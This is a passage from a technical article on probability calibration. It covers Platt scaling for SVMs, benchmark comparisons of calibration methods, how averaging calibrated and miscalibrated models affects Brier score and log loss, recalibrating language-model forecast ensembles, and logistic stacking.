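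The input to the second sigmoid also matters. Manokhin and Grønhaug define a calibration method as a map from class probabilities to class probabilities. Their formula for Platt scaling takes "the uncalibrated score" as input, with no mention of log-odds, so they most likely fitted the sigmoid directly to probabilities.

For an SVM that Platt scaling has already calibrated well, the choice of input decides whether a second round does harm. The first sigmoid gives log-odds of L = −Af − B. A second sigmoid with parameters A′ and B′, fitted to those log-odds, gives

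$$-A'L - B' = A'A f + (A'B - B').$$

This is still linear in the SVM's score, so the second round only refits A and B on new data. If A′ = −1 and B′ = 0, the probabilities stay the same.

A second sigmoid fitted to the probabilities cannot leave them all unchanged. In the earlier example, the sigmoid kept 0.2 and 0.8 the same but lowered 0.99 to 0.91. If 99% of the cases originally given 0.99 are positive, their average log loss rises from 0.056 to about 0.12. The increase is larger when the SVM is more confident and accurate.

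Manokhin and Grønhaug also put the SVM at a disadvantage by encoding categories as integers, doing no model-specific preprocessing and leaving all settings untuned. Tree-based classifiers still work fairly well under these conditions, but an SVM with an RBF kernel does not, because a feature measured in thousands can outweigh one measured in single digits when the kernel computes how close two cases are. The SVM's failure to reach the top four by log loss is therefore weak evidence of how well a properly prepared SVM can perform.

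### Log-odds against probabilities in CalArena

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) tested the choice of input directly in *CalArena*. Their benchmark collects predictions from models that other researchers had trained. The two-class part has 832 combinations of model and data set from older tabular methods, 314 from newer tabular neural networks and 13 from image classifiers. They fitted 19 calibration methods to each model's predictions on a validation set and measured the change on a test set.

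The main measure of each method is the fall it produces in the Brier score. No calibration map can reduce the refinement loss, so any improvement must come from better calibration. A map that blurs useful distinctions between examples increases the refinement loss, which raises the score. The table gives the average fall, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Older tabular models | Newer tabular models | Image classifiers |
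|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 0.36 | 0.25 | 3.21 |
| Beta calibration | 0.34 | 0.25 | 3.17 |
| Sigmoid on log-odds | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.39 |
| Venn–Abers | 0.28 | 0.16 | 3.48 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.23 | 0.15 | 3.02 |
| Sigmoid on probabilities | 0.16 | 0.05 | 1.08 |

The sigmoid on log-odds did better than the sigmoid on probabilities in all three groups, by a factor of two to five. On tabular data, all the average gains were small and uncertain. The 95% interval for the sigmoid on log-odds was 0.30 ± 0.39 for the older models and 0.25 ± 0.48 for the newer ones. Image classifiers improved clearly, with an interval of 3.39 ± 1.53.

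Berta and colleagues also counted how often each method beat the others, treating the uncalibrated model as one more competitor. Averaged over the three groups, quadratic scaling won most often, followed by the sigmoid on log-odds and beta calibration. On the older tabular models, the sigmoid on probabilities won less often than no calibration, although it lowered the Brier score on average. Manokhin and Grønhaug found the same combination of average improvement and a poor success rate for Platt scaling.

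Other measures don't always agree with the Brier score. For image classifiers, the sigmoid on probabilities lowered the ECE by 0.036, while the sigmoid on log-odds lowered it by only 0.028. The sigmoid on probabilities also lowered log loss slightly more, by an average of 1.10 against 1.02, though both figures are uncertain by almost 0.6. For log loss to fall that much, the uncalibrated classifiers must have averaged above 1, which is worse than the 0.693 from giving every case a probability of one half. Some of them must have given the true class a probability close to zero. A sigmoid on probabilities limits how extreme a forecast can be, which removes the worst of these mistakes but also weakens forecasts that were rightly confident.

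Berta and colleagues calculated log-odds from stored probabilities instead of using the models' original internal scores. This could lose precision when a probability is very close to 0 or 1. They checked this on image classifiers with several classes, where the original scores were available, and found that starting from the probabilities was never significantly worse. Anyone calibrating an SVM has the original scores anyway and can fit the sigmoid to those.

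### Why the old and new results differ

Platt scaling looks dependable in the 2005 comparison but unreliable in the January 2026 averages. Much of this gap comes from differences among the three experiments.

| | Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana | Manokhin and Grønhaug | Berta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVMs | Many kernels and settings | One untuned SVM among 21 classifiers | None |
| Input to the sigmoid | Each model's own output | Probabilities, most likely | Probabilities and log-odds, tested separately |
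| Training data of the uncalibrated model | Same as the calibrated model | More than the calibrated model | Same as the calibrated model |

Most models in the newer benchmarks minimise log loss or something close to it, which directly rewards good probabilities. A calibration method then has little to correct and can easily add noise. SVMs use the hinge loss, which gives no such reward, so a finding that Platt scaling rarely helps CatBoost is no evidence that it rarely helps SVMs. The 2005 results already showed large gains for SVMs and none for models that were well calibrated to start with.

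Neural networks, by contrast, have become less well calibrated. The small networks of 2005, trained on 4,000 cases, were generally well calibrated without correction, but the uncalibrated image classifiers in CalArena beat fewer than 20% of their calibrated competitors. Good calibration therefore can't be assumed for deep networks in general.

The input to the sigmoid also partly explains why Platt scaling made neural networks' probabilities worse in the 2005 experiments. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana passed each model's output straight into the sigmoid, and a neural network's output is already a probability. They noticed that the fitted sigmoids had trouble at the extremes and pushed predictions away from 0 and 1. Using log-odds as input would largely have avoided this problem.

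Manokhin and Grønhaug trained the uncalibrated model on all four training folds, but set aside some of those cases for calibration when they trained the calibrated one. They point out that this mixes the effect of calibration with the effect of having less training data. If the four folds hold 800 cases and 200 go to calibration, for example, the calibrated model is trained on only 600. If the model's probabilities were already good, calibrating it this way can only make them worse.

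The other two experiments don't measure the effect of setting aside training data for calibration. Berta and colleagues compare the same trained model before and after calibration, which isolates the effect of the calibration map. In the 2005 experiment, the uncalibrated models were trained on 4,000 cases although another 1,000 were available. Anyone deciding whether to hold out a calibration set needs to account for the lost training data. Pooling out-of-fold scores and then training the final SVM on all the cases avoids most of that loss. None of the three experiments explicitly tested this design for SVMs, though the "uncalibrated" SVM may have used it internally.

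### What this means for an SVM

A Platt-scaled SVM can give good probabilities when the scaling is applied to its raw scores. It did so on eight varied problems in a 2005 comparison, and in Rüping's experiments on 11 data sets it performed close to kernel logistic regression. The 2005 ranking against other methods is out of date because it predates TabICL and CatBoost, which had average ranks of 2.52 and 3.79 out of 21 by log loss on TabArena.

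Recent direct measurements are scarce. *TorchKM* reports an ECE of 0.044 and a Brier score of 0.130 for Platt-scaled probabilities from one of its kernel classifiers on an independent test set, with a reliability curve close to the diagonal. Chance alone could produce an ECE of that size, since perfectly calibrated forecasts with the same Brier score would have an ECE of about 0.04 on 500 test cases in ten equal bins. An ECE of 0.044 would point to some real miscalibration if there were 5,000 cases, where chance would produce only about 0.013. This is a single test, with no figure for the same classifier before calibration.

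The evidence for replacing the sigmoid with beta calibration or quadratic scaling comes from models other than SVMs. In CalArena, quadratic scaling lowered the Brier score by only 0.0006 more than a sigmoid applied to the log-odds for older tabular models, and the two methods performed equally well for newer ones. Platt scaling uses an SVM's raw score in place of the log-odds, so the gain for SVMs may be just as small. But SVMs are trained with a different loss, so the relationship between their scores and the true probabilities could depart further from a sigmoid.

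The sigmoid and isotonic regression nearly tied in 2005. Beta calibration, like both of them, is limited to rising curves, so it is unlikely to bring a large gain on similar problems. Quadratic scaling could gain slightly more because it can also fit curves that fall.

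## Averaging: how one miscalibrated model can make the mean worse

People often average an SVM's probabilities with those of other models. An overconfident SVM can pull the average to the wrong side of one half, and the ensemble then does worse than its best member alone. Calibrating every member first prevents this, but the average of calibrated probabilities is underconfident, which is a milder problem.

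### One overconfident member

Suppose that positives and negatives are equally common and that two models classify every case. Model A gives a probability of 0.75 or 0.25 and picks the right class 75% of the time, so it is calibrated. Model B gives 0.99 or 0.01 but picks the right class only 60% of the time. Fitting an SVM's sigmoid to training scores that completely separate the classes can produce a model like B. Within each class, the two models make their mistakes independently. The expected counts in 1,000 cases are as follows.

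| A | B | Cases | Positives | Fraction positive | Mean of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.99 | 275 | 225 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 0.75 | 0.01 | 225 | 150 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.99 | 225 | 75 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 0.01 | 275 | 50 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The models disagree on 450 cases, and A is right on 300 of them. But the mean falls on B's side every time, because B's probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 are further from 0.5 than A's 0.75 and 0.25. Even with equal weights, when an ensemble has two members and a threshold of 0.5, the more extreme probability decides every disagreement.

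The ensemble therefore has the same 60% accuracy as B. Its Brier score is 0.220, compared with 0.1875 for A alone, and its log loss is 0.629, compared with 0.562. The ranking is also worse, with the AUC falling from 0.75 to 0.72.

### Why recalibrating this mean does not repair it

The usual calibration maps cannot turn the mean into the correct probabilities here. Only a third of the cases with a mean of 0.62 are positive, compared with two thirds of the cases with a mean of 0.38. A correct map would have to turn 0.62 into 0.33 and 0.38 into 0.67, falling as the mean rises. Platt scaling with a negative A always rises, and isotonic regression and beta calibration never fall.

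To find the best that such a map can do, let u be the new probability for the cases at 0.62 and v the new probability for the cases at 0.38. The two groups are the same size, so the avoidable part of their squared error is proportional to

$$\left(u-\tfrac13\right)^2+\left(v-\tfrac23\right)^2.$$

If u cannot be smaller than v, this is lowest when both are one half. The map can still correct the cases where the models agree, moving 0.87 to 0.82 and 0.13 to 0.18. With unlimited data, isotonic regression would do this and reach a Brier score of 0.194. A strictly increasing map can only come close to that score, and a sigmoid fitted to the mean's log-odds only gets to 0.210. Both scores are still worse than A's alone. Quadratic scaling doesn't improve on the sigmoid, because the two classes are mirror images in this example and the best squared term is zero.

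A lookup table that swapped the two middle values would solve the problem, with a Brier score of 0.182, but only because each combination of outputs from A and B happens to have its own mean. If B had given 0.75 and 0.25 while still being right 60% of the time, every disagreement would have a mean of exactly 0.5. Any function of the mean would then give the same output whether A or B had given the 0.75, and the lowest Brier score it could reach would be 0.194.

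### The same mean with B calibrated

Calibrating B before averaging changes its probabilities to 0.60 and 0.40. The mean is now 0.675 when both models predict the positive class and 0.575 when only A does. The averaged prediction matches A's whenever the models disagree, so accuracy returns to 75%.

The Brier score improves from 0.220 to 0.197 but is still worse than A's 0.1875. The cases are now in the right order, but the probabilities are too close to one half. Of the cases with a mean of 0.675, 82% are positive, and of those with a mean of 0.575, 67% are. Since the order is right, an increasing map can correct the values, which lowers the Brier score to 0.182.

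| Forecast | Both favour positive | Only A favours positive | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.75 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.188 | 0.562 |
| B alone, overconfident | 0.99 | 0.01 | 60% | 0.392 | 1.848 |
| Mean with B overconfident | 0.87 | 0.38 | 60% | 0.220 | 0.629 |
| Mean with B calibrated | 0.675 | 0.575 | 75% | 0.197 | 0.584 |
| The same mean, recalibrated | 0.82 | 0.67 | 75% | 0.182 | 0.547 |

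One might hope to skip the last step by giving B some other level of confidence. If B gives q or 1 − q, the Brier score of the equally weighted mean is

$$0.3094 - 0.3375\,q + 0.25\,q^2.$$

This reaches its minimum of 0.195 at q = 0.675. So no choice of q makes the plain mean better than A, even though B carries information that A lacks. Stacking can learn unequal weights instead.

Adding the models' log-odds, which is the same as multiplying their odds, gives the right answer without fitting anything. By Bayes' rule, the odds from independent pieces of evidence multiply. A probability of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3, and 0.60 corresponds to odds of 1.5. When both models favour the positive class, the odds are 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, a probability of 0.82. When only A does, they are 3/1.5 = 2, a probability of 0.67. If the classes were not equally common, the two models' log-odds would each include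 the base rate, so the combined log-odds would be their sum minus the log-odds of the base rate.

Summing log-odds, however, requires each member to add separate evidence and to be calibrated. If B were an exact copy of A, it would add no evidence, but multiplying the odds would give 9 and turn a correct 0.75 into 0.90. If B instead outputs 0.99 and 0.01, its odds of 99 outweigh A's odds of 3, and the Brier score rises to 0.382, far worse than the plain mean's 0.220.

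### What averaging does guarantee

The overconfident B makes the mean worse than A, but the mean is still much better than B. This is no accident. Let the members give probabilities p₁, …, p_M with weights w₁, …, w_M that add up to 1, let p̄ be their weighted mean, and let y be the outcome. Write each member's error as (p_m − p̄) + (p̄ − y) and square it. The cross terms cancel when added up, because the weighted deviations from a weighted mean sum to zero, and what remains is

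$$(\bar p-y)^2=\sum_m w_m(p_m-y)^2-\sum_m w_m(p_m-\bar p)^2.$$

The last term, the spread of the members around their mean, cannot be negative. So on every case the squared error of the mean is at most the weighted average of the members' squared errors, and the same holds for the Brier score on any data set. This is true even if the members are miscalibrated or dependent. In the example, A and the overconfident B have an average Brier score of 0.290 and an average spread of 0.070, so the Brier score of the mean is 0.290 − 0.070 = 0.220.

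Log loss has the same guarantee because the negative logarithm is also convex. The members' average Brier score or log loss can't exceed the worst member's, so by either measure the mean can be worse than the best member but not worse than all of them. Accuracy and ECE have no such guarantee. The first mean's accuracy of 60% is below the members' average of 67.5%, and the mean with B calibrated has an ECE of 0.12 although both members have an ECE of zero.

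The formula also implies that the equally weighted mean of two members has a worse Brier score than the better member when the gap between the members' Brier scores is more than half the mean squared difference between their probabilities. With B overconfident, the gap is 0.205 and half the mean squared difference is 0.139. With B calibrated, these values are 0.053 and 0.034, so the mean is still worse than the better member, but by less.

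How useful the guarantee is depends on the ensemble's members. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a system that predicts real-world events with a language model, uses the convexity argument to justify averaging several runs of the same model. In that case, the members' average score is the expected score of a single run, so averaging should improve on a single run. But the argument doesn't guarantee that averaging a good model with a weaker one will improve on the good model alone.

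Averaging two models often gives a worse score than using the better one alone. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) averaged 1,121 pairs of language-model forecasters with equal weights, and the mean had a worse Brier score than the better member in 385 pairs (34%). The pairs left out the strongest forecaster in each comparison group, and some pairs appeared in more than one group, so the figure is not a general failure rate.

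### Why averaging calibrated forecasts destroys calibration

When A gives 0.75 and B gives 0.60, the correct probability is 0.82, higher than either. Each model's probability reflects the uncertainty left by its limited information, and agreement between two partly independent models reduces that uncertainty. A weighted mean of the two probabilities lies between them, so it cannot reach 0.82.

A short calculation shows that this happens whenever two calibrated forecasts differ. For a calibrated forecast p, the covariance of p with the outcome Y equals the variance of p, because the expected outcome at each value of p is p itself. For the mean p̄ of two calibrated forecasts, this gives

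$$\mathrm{cov}(\bar p,Y)=\tfrac12\big(\mathrm{var}\,p_1+\mathrm{var}\,p_2\big)=\mathrm{var}\,\bar p+\tfrac14 E\big[(p_1-p_2)^2\big].$$

Dividing the covariance of the outcome and p̄ by the variance of p̄ gives the slope of the straight line that best predicts the outcome from the mean. A calibrated forecast has a slope of exactly 1. Here the slope is greater than 1 unless the two forecasts always agree, so the mean is underconfident. In the example, the variance of the mean is 0.0194 and the extra term is 0.0169, so the slope is (0.0194 + 0.0169) / 0.0194, or 1.87. Stretching the mean away from one half by that factor lowers the Brier score by 0.0194 × 0.87², or 0.015, which is nearly all of the improvement from 0.197 to 0.182.

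Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, prove much more generally that a weighted mean of calibrated forecasts is too spread out when the forecasts differ. This holds for any number of members, any positive weights and any numerical outcome. They look at where each outcome falls within the forecast distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a calibrated forecast, these positions are spread evenly, with a variance of 1/12. An outcome's position under the combined forecast is the weighted mean of its positions under the members. Unless the members' positions are perfectly correlated, this mean has a variance below 1/12, so outcomes fall too close to the middle of the combined forecast. Gneiting and Ranjan also show that, for outcomes with only two values, evenly spread positions are equivalent to calibration in the ordinary sense.

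They also prove that if the members are calibrated and their forecasts sometimes differ, a weighted mean of those forecasts with positive weights can never be the correct probability given all of them. They credit the two-class case to Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995) and to their own 2010 paper.

A mean can lose calibration and still score better than its members. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example in which two calibrated models each output 0.25 or 0.75, and all four combinations are equally likely. The case is never positive when both output 0.25, always positive when both output 0.75, and positive half the time when they differ. The mean is badly underconfident, since a mean of 0.25 should be 0 and a mean of 0.75 should be 1. Yet its Brier score is 0.156, better than the 0.1875 of either member, and recalibrating it lowers the score to 0.125. Unlike in the earlier example,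 the two members are equally good, so averaging does not mix in a weaker model.

The same effect can be useful when the members are overconfident. Gneiting and Ranjan suggest that this partly explains why simple averages work well in practice, since real forecasts are often too narrow and averaging widens them. If all the members are overconfident to a similar degree, the mean may happen to be close to calibrated. Calibrating the members then removes the overconfidence that offset the effect of averaging.

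### Whether to calibrate the members at all

*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) examines this question for neural networks that classify images. Its main theoretical result concerns a weak kind of calibration, in which a model's average confidence in its predicted class equals its accuracy over the whole data set. If the members and their mean are all calibrated in this sense, the ensemble cannot be more accurate than its members are on average.

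The proof starts with the ensemble's confidence in its predicted class, which is the mean of the members' probabilities for that class. Each member gives that class at most the probability it gives the class it predicts itself. So the ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the members' average confidence, which equals their average accuracy if they are calibrated. If the ensemble's confidence also matched its accuracy, its accuracy could not exceed that average either.

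The result implies that an ensemble of calibrated models must be underconfident if it is more accurate than its members are on average, which is usually the reason for building an ensemble. Models A and B are both calibrated and have an average accuracy of 67.5%. Averaging their probabilities gives an accuracy of 75% but an average confidence of only 63%.

Wu and Gales tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with ensembles of four kinds of network. They used temperature scaling, which divides a network's outputs by a single number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. With two classes, this is a sigmoid on the log-odds with an adjustable slope and no shift. When they calibrated the members at their optimal temperatures, the ensembles were underconfident. They then compared scaling each member before averaging against scaling the mean, choosing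 the temperatures to minimise the ECE on 5,000 validation images. The table gives the ECE on the test images, in percentage points.

| Network | Ensemble accuracy | No scaling | Members scaled | Mean scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 49% | 11.55 | 3.24 | 2.19 |
| DenseNet-100 | 81% | 2.54 | 2.08 | 1.83 |
| DenseNet-121 | 83% | 1.58 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| Wide ResNet | 83% | 3.22 | 1.88 | 1.82 |

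Scaling the mean gave a lower ECE than scaling each member for all four networks, but the difference was within the margin of error for the three more accurate ones. For DenseNet-100, both kinds of scaling made the log loss worse, from 0.670 to 0.691 and 0.685. This can happen when temperatures are chosen by ECE. The results favour scaling the mean, mainly because it is at least as good and needs one temperature instead of one per member.

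Wu and Gales also found that ensemble accuracy hardly changed over a wide range of temperatures, so badly calibrated members did little harm to the predicted classes. The members of each ensemble were networks of the same kind and shared one temperature, so they were all overconfident or underconfident together, and none dominated the average. In the example of A and B, the harm comes from a difference in calibration between the members. Averaging an SVM with a random forest is closer to that example than averaging ten copies of one network.

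The case for calibrating after averaging has become stronger since 2021. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado averaged two logistic regressions, each using one of two features, on simulated data. Both models were nearly calibrated, but their mean was much less so, and the size of the difference varied with the correlation between the features. When the members differ in calibration, however, calibrating only the mean is not enough, as the first mean above shows. The members need correcting before they are averaged, and the mean then needs its own correction.

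### Ways to recalibrate a mean

The simplest correction is a sigmoid on the log-odds of the mean. Fitted to the mean of A and the calibrated B, it has a slope of 2.1 and no shift. It turns 0.675 into 0.82 and 0.575 into 0.65, while the correct values are 0.82 and 0.67. The resulting Brier score is 0.182.

The beta-transformed linear pool, which Ranjan and Gneiting proposed in 2010, takes a weighted mean of the members' probabilities and passes it through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. If both parameters of that distribution are 1, the mean stays as it is. If both are 4, 0.675 becomes 0.84 and 0.575 becomes 0.66, again with a Brier score of 0.182. Unequal parameters allow a different correction at each end. (Beta calibration also takes its name from the beta distribution, but it uses a different formula.)

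According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), maximum likelihood can estimate the weights and the two parameters together, whether or not the members are calibrated. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) uses the method to combine two weather forecasts and describes the result as calibrated. That description goes further than the theory, because Gneiting and Ranjan prove only that suitable parameters can always give the combined forecast the right overall spread, and they note that a forecast with the right spread can still be miscalibrated.

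A third method multiplies the average log-odds of the members by a number d. With M members, d = 1 gives the plain average of the log-odds and d = M gives their sum. The sum is right for independent evidence and the plain average is right for identical calibrated members, so real ensembles usually need a d between 1 and M. Forecasting researchers call this extremizing. Peng and colleagues trace two reasons for it to earlier work: forecasters' probabilities are squeezed towards 0.5, and each forecaster has only part of the available information. The less their information overlaps, the larger d should be.

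*AIA Forecaster* shows that extremizing is the same as applying a sigmoid with slope d to the mean obtained by averaging log-odds. The sigmoid can also be applied to the ordinary mean or any other combined forecast.

A flexible recalibration curve can overfit when applied to an average, as it can with a single model. On a data set of German credit records, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recalibrated the mean of a logistic regression and a random forest with a smooth increasing curve, and the log loss on test cases rose from 0.52 to 0.75. The mean had little miscalibration, and errors in the fitted curve raised the loss more than the correction lowered it.

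### Platt scaling on averaged language-model forecasts

Since 2025, researchers have applied these corrections to language models that forecast events, such as whether a share price will rise or a candidate will win. The system in *AIA Forecaster* runs a language model with web search ten times on each question. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark, the Brier score was 0.1182 for a single run and 0.1140 for the mean of ten runs. The table shows the score after various corrections. "Same benchmark" means that the correction for each question was fitted to the other questions, and "other benchmark" means that it was fitted to an older set of questions.

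| Correction | Nothing fitted | Fitted on same benchmark | Fitted on other benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid on the mean's log-odds | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Average log-odds times √3 | 0.1085 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |

The report calls the method in the first row Platt scaling, but the version it prefers has no fitted parameters. It fixes the slope at √3, about 1.73, a value proposed in earlier theoretical work, and leaves out the shift. This turns a probability of 0.6 into 0.67 and 0.8 into 0.92. The fixed slope did almost as well as one fitted to the benchmark itself and better than one fitted to other data. In the two-model example with B calibrated, applying the same slope to the mean would lower its Brier score from 0.197 to 0.183.

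Averaging itself explains little of this gain. The ten runs differed little, since averaging them lowered the Brier score by only about 0.004, which equals their average spread. If the single runs had been calibrated, stretching their mean would have gained roughly the square of that spread divided by the variance of the mean. Even for a variance as low as 0.05, that is less than 0.0004, while the sigmoid gained 0.0064. Most of the underconfidence must therefore have been in the single runs. The report reaches a similar conclusion from the model's written reasoning, which moves estimates towards one half as a hedge.

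*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) also finds that single forecasts from Claude Sonnet 4 are miscalibrated. Platt scaling lowered their Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129 but left the AUC at 0.723, because an increasing function doesn't change how the forecasts rank. Averaging three runs lowered the Brier score only to 0.143 but raised the AUC to 0.736. There is reason to use both, since scaling improves calibration and averaging improves ranking.

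The fixed slope does not suit every forecaster. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied the same √3 to forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search, and the Brier score rose from 0.1517 to 0.1542. One passage describes the input as an ensemble mean, but 0.1517 is the score of a single run. The plain mean of ten runs scored 0.1417, and the paper does not report what the slope would have done to that mean, so the result doesn't contradict *AIA Forecaster* on averaged forecasts. It does show that stretching a single noisy run is risky, because the stretch enlarges random errors along with the signal. Averaging ten of these runs lowered the score by 0.010, more than twice as much as averaging did in the earlier system, so these runs were also noisier.

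Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, applied Platt scaling to combined forecasts from several runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro and found no statistically clear improvement overall. A version with a separate shift for each question source did no better. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, ordinary Platt scaling gave small gains, which were larger on questions where the model did not see a market price or other crowd forecast. A crowd forecast in the prompt already anchors the model's probability, so there is less for the sigmoid to correct.

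## Stacking: what a second-level model can and cannot repair

Stacking trains a second-level model on the members' outputs. This model receives each output separately, so it can treat a case where A gives 0.75 and B gives 0.01 differently from one where A gives 0.25 and B gives 0.99.

### Logistic stacking step by step

Wolpert (1992), in *Stacked Generalization*, introduced the method. A common version for probabilities uses a logistic regression as the second level:

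1. Use cross-validation to get every member's out-of-fold probabilities for the labelled cases.
2. Convert these probabilities to log-odds. This gives a table with a row for each case and a column for each member.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the labels from the columns.
4. Train every member again on all the cases. For a new case, put the new members' log-odds into the logistic regression.

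If L₁, …, L_M are the members' log-odds, the stack's probability p satisfies

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w_0 + w_1L_1 + \dots + w_ML_M.$$

An SVM can contribute its raw score f instead of log-odds. If it is the only member, the second-level model's log-odds are w₀ + w₁f, which is Platt scaling with A = −w₁ and B = −w₀. With several members, each weight both corrects a member's slope and sets how much that member counts. One shift, w₀, is enough because separate shifts would add up to a single constant.

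In the earlier two-model example, A is calibrated, while B always gives 0.99 or 0.01 but is right only 60% of the time. B's log-odds are therefore ±log 99, or ±4.60, when 60% accuracy warrants only ±log 1.5, or ±0.41. A weight of 0.41/4.60, or 0.09, shrinks B's log-odds to the right size. A gets a weight of 1, and the shift is 0. The stack then gives the correct probabilities, with a Brier score of 0.182, compared with 0.1875 for A alone.

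If B were calibrated, its weight would be 1 and the stack would give the same probabilities as it does with B overconfident. Fitting the stack without a penalty on the weights undoes any stretch or shift of a member's log-odds, which a weighted average of probabilities can't do. With B overconfident, the best average gives B a weight of 13% and has a Brier score of 0.183. With B calibrated, the best average has a slightly worse score of 0.187, because averaging leaves the combined probabilities underconfident. The ensemble-building library AutoGluon nevertheless uses a weighted ensemble as its last layer, according to its *How It Works*.

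A small weight in the stack can mean that a member is overconfident or that it repeats evidence the other members already supply. If B were an exact copy of A, the data would determine only the sum of their weights. Fitting a one-member stack to each member distinguishes the two cases, because an overconfident member gets a slope below 1 even on its own.

In *Evidential joint calibration of binary SVM classifiers*, Minary, Pichon and colleagues fitted one logistic regression to the raw scores of three SVMs, using Platt's softened targets. They also tested a version that reports a range of probabilities instead of a single one. On six data sets, that version always had a lower error rate than calibrating each SVM separately and combining the results with a fixed rule. The single-probability version did nearly as well. Part of the advantage may come from having more data, because the joint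 fit used the calibration cases of all three SVMs, while each separate fit used only its own.

### Probabilities as inputs and simple second levels

Wolpert called the choice of members, inputs and second-level model a "black art". In one of his 1992 experiments, three models predicted how to pronounce a letter in English text, each using only one letter from the window of text around it. They were right 23%, 69% and 25% of the time, and the stack was right 88% of the time. The second-level model received only the predicted sounds, without probabilities. The gain was so large because each model had information the others lacked, which is less true of models trained on the same features.

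Ting and Witten (1999), in *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, compared labels with probabilities as inputs to the second-level model. They stacked a decision tree, naive Bayes and a nearest-neighbour method, and tried four second-level models on ten data sets. The table counts the data sets on which each stack had a lower or higher error rate than the member chosen as best by cross-validation.

| Second-level model | Labels: lower / higher | Probabilities: lower / higher |
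|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 5 / 2 | 9 / 0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 5 / 4 | 6 / 4 |
| Naive Bayes | 7 / 2 | 4 / 6 |
| Decision tree | 5 / 3 | 3 / 7 |

Probabilities helped only with a suitable second-level model. Linear regression did best, with significant gains on the four largest data sets. It also worked well when some members were very inaccurate. On a set of vowel recordings, naive Bayes had an error rate of 51% and nearest neighbours 2.6%. A majority vote of the three members had an error rate of 13.0%, while the stack, with nearly all its weight on nearest neighbours, reached 2.5%. Ting and Witten measured only error rates, so their results are indirect evidence about the quality of a stack's probabilities. They also suggested a logistic model for the second level but did not test it.

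Wolpert had already explained why second-level models should be "relatively global, smooth". Suppose a member is right 70% of the time whatever it predicts. If the second level estimates the member's reliability from only three similar cases, there is a 22% chance that the member was wrong in at least two of them. The second level will then reverse the member's prediction, even though that prediction is still 70% likely to be right. A model that pools hundreds of cases rarely makes this mistake.

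Despite the success of 1999, *Stacking with an Extended Set of Meta-Level Attributes and MLR* reports that existing stacking methods did no better than choosing the best member by cross-validation. Stacking did do better when the second-level model was also given inputs based on each member's certainty. More recent evidence supports the advice to keep the second-level model simple. In *CORE-STACK+* (2026), a three-layer neural network trained on about 25,000 out-of-fold rows reached 83.2% accuracy, 1.0% below a linear model with a penalty on its weights.

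### Outputs on memorised cases

Step 1 is easy to skip, since the members can produce probabilities for their own training cases without extra fitting. Suppose B has memorised its training data, so that its forecasts of 0.99 and 0.01 favour the correct class for 99% of those cases but still for only 60% of new ones. B looks perfectly calibrated on the training data, so the second level gives it a weight of 1 instead of 0.09. The stack's log loss is 0.05 on the training cases and 1.63 on new ones. Fitting the second level to out-of-fold outputs would have reduced the loss on new cases to 0.55, compared with 0.69 for a constant forecast of one half. If B had separated the training cases completely, its weight would have grown without limit unless a penalty was applied.

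The second level therefore gives the most excess weight to the most overfitted member. The warning signs are a large weight on a flexible member whose own validation loss is poor, and a stack whose validation loss is far above its training loss. Validation loss is the log loss on cases that neither the members nor the second level used. Accuracy is not a substitute for it. In *Ensemble Classification and Cancer-Specific Gene Signatures from Quality-Aware Hybrid Gene Selection* (2026), a stack was slightly more accurate than a single logistic regression but had a worse log loss.

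Out-of-fold outputs largely solve the problem. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), which covers 2,047 data sets, predicted that even out-of-fold stacking would inflate measured performance, but found a small effect in the opposite direction. *AutoGluon-Tabular* (2020) warns that some overfitting can remain in out-of-fold outputs and grow with each layer, so stacks with more than two levels need more care.

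### Too few cases for the number of members

A logistic stack of M members has M + 1 parameters. When n is large, fitting k parameters to n cases adds about k/(2n) to the expected log loss on new cases. In the two-model example, a perfectly fitted stack improves on A's log loss by 0.015, from 0.562 to 0.547. A stack that has to estimate its three parameters from data therefore needs about 100 cases to match A's expected log loss. With 18 more members that did not improve the predictions, it would need about 700.

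With too few cases, refitting the second level on different subsets of the data changes the weights a lot. Two similar members may get large weights of opposite sign, such as 3 and −2. Removing a member or penalising large weights lowers the validation loss. But a negative weight does not prove a fault. Ting and Witten found weights as low as −0.42 on one data set, and forbidding negative weights hardly changed the error rates on any of their ten data sets.

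Small data sets also make stacking hard to evaluate. *Machine Learning Based Prediction of Surgical Outcomes in Chronic Rhinosinusitis* (2026) used logistic regression to combine six models, including an SVM. The stack's accuracy was 0.81, compared with 0.85 for a neural network alone. The reported precision and recall are consistent with a test set of 105 patients, 85 of them in the larger class. If so, the gap is about four patients, and predicting the larger class for everyone would also have scored 0.81. A gap this small is weak evidence that the stack was worse than the network, but the stack's accuracy is no reason to prefer it.

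### Penalties and tiny probabilities

A penalty on large weights reduces overfitting, but its effect depends on the scale of the inputs. Many stacks use probabilities as inputs instead of log-odds, as *Customer Churn Prediction on Structured Data Using FT-Transformer and Stacking Ensembles* (2026) does. When positives are rare, these probabilities are all close to zero, so the weights have to be very large, which the penalty discourages.

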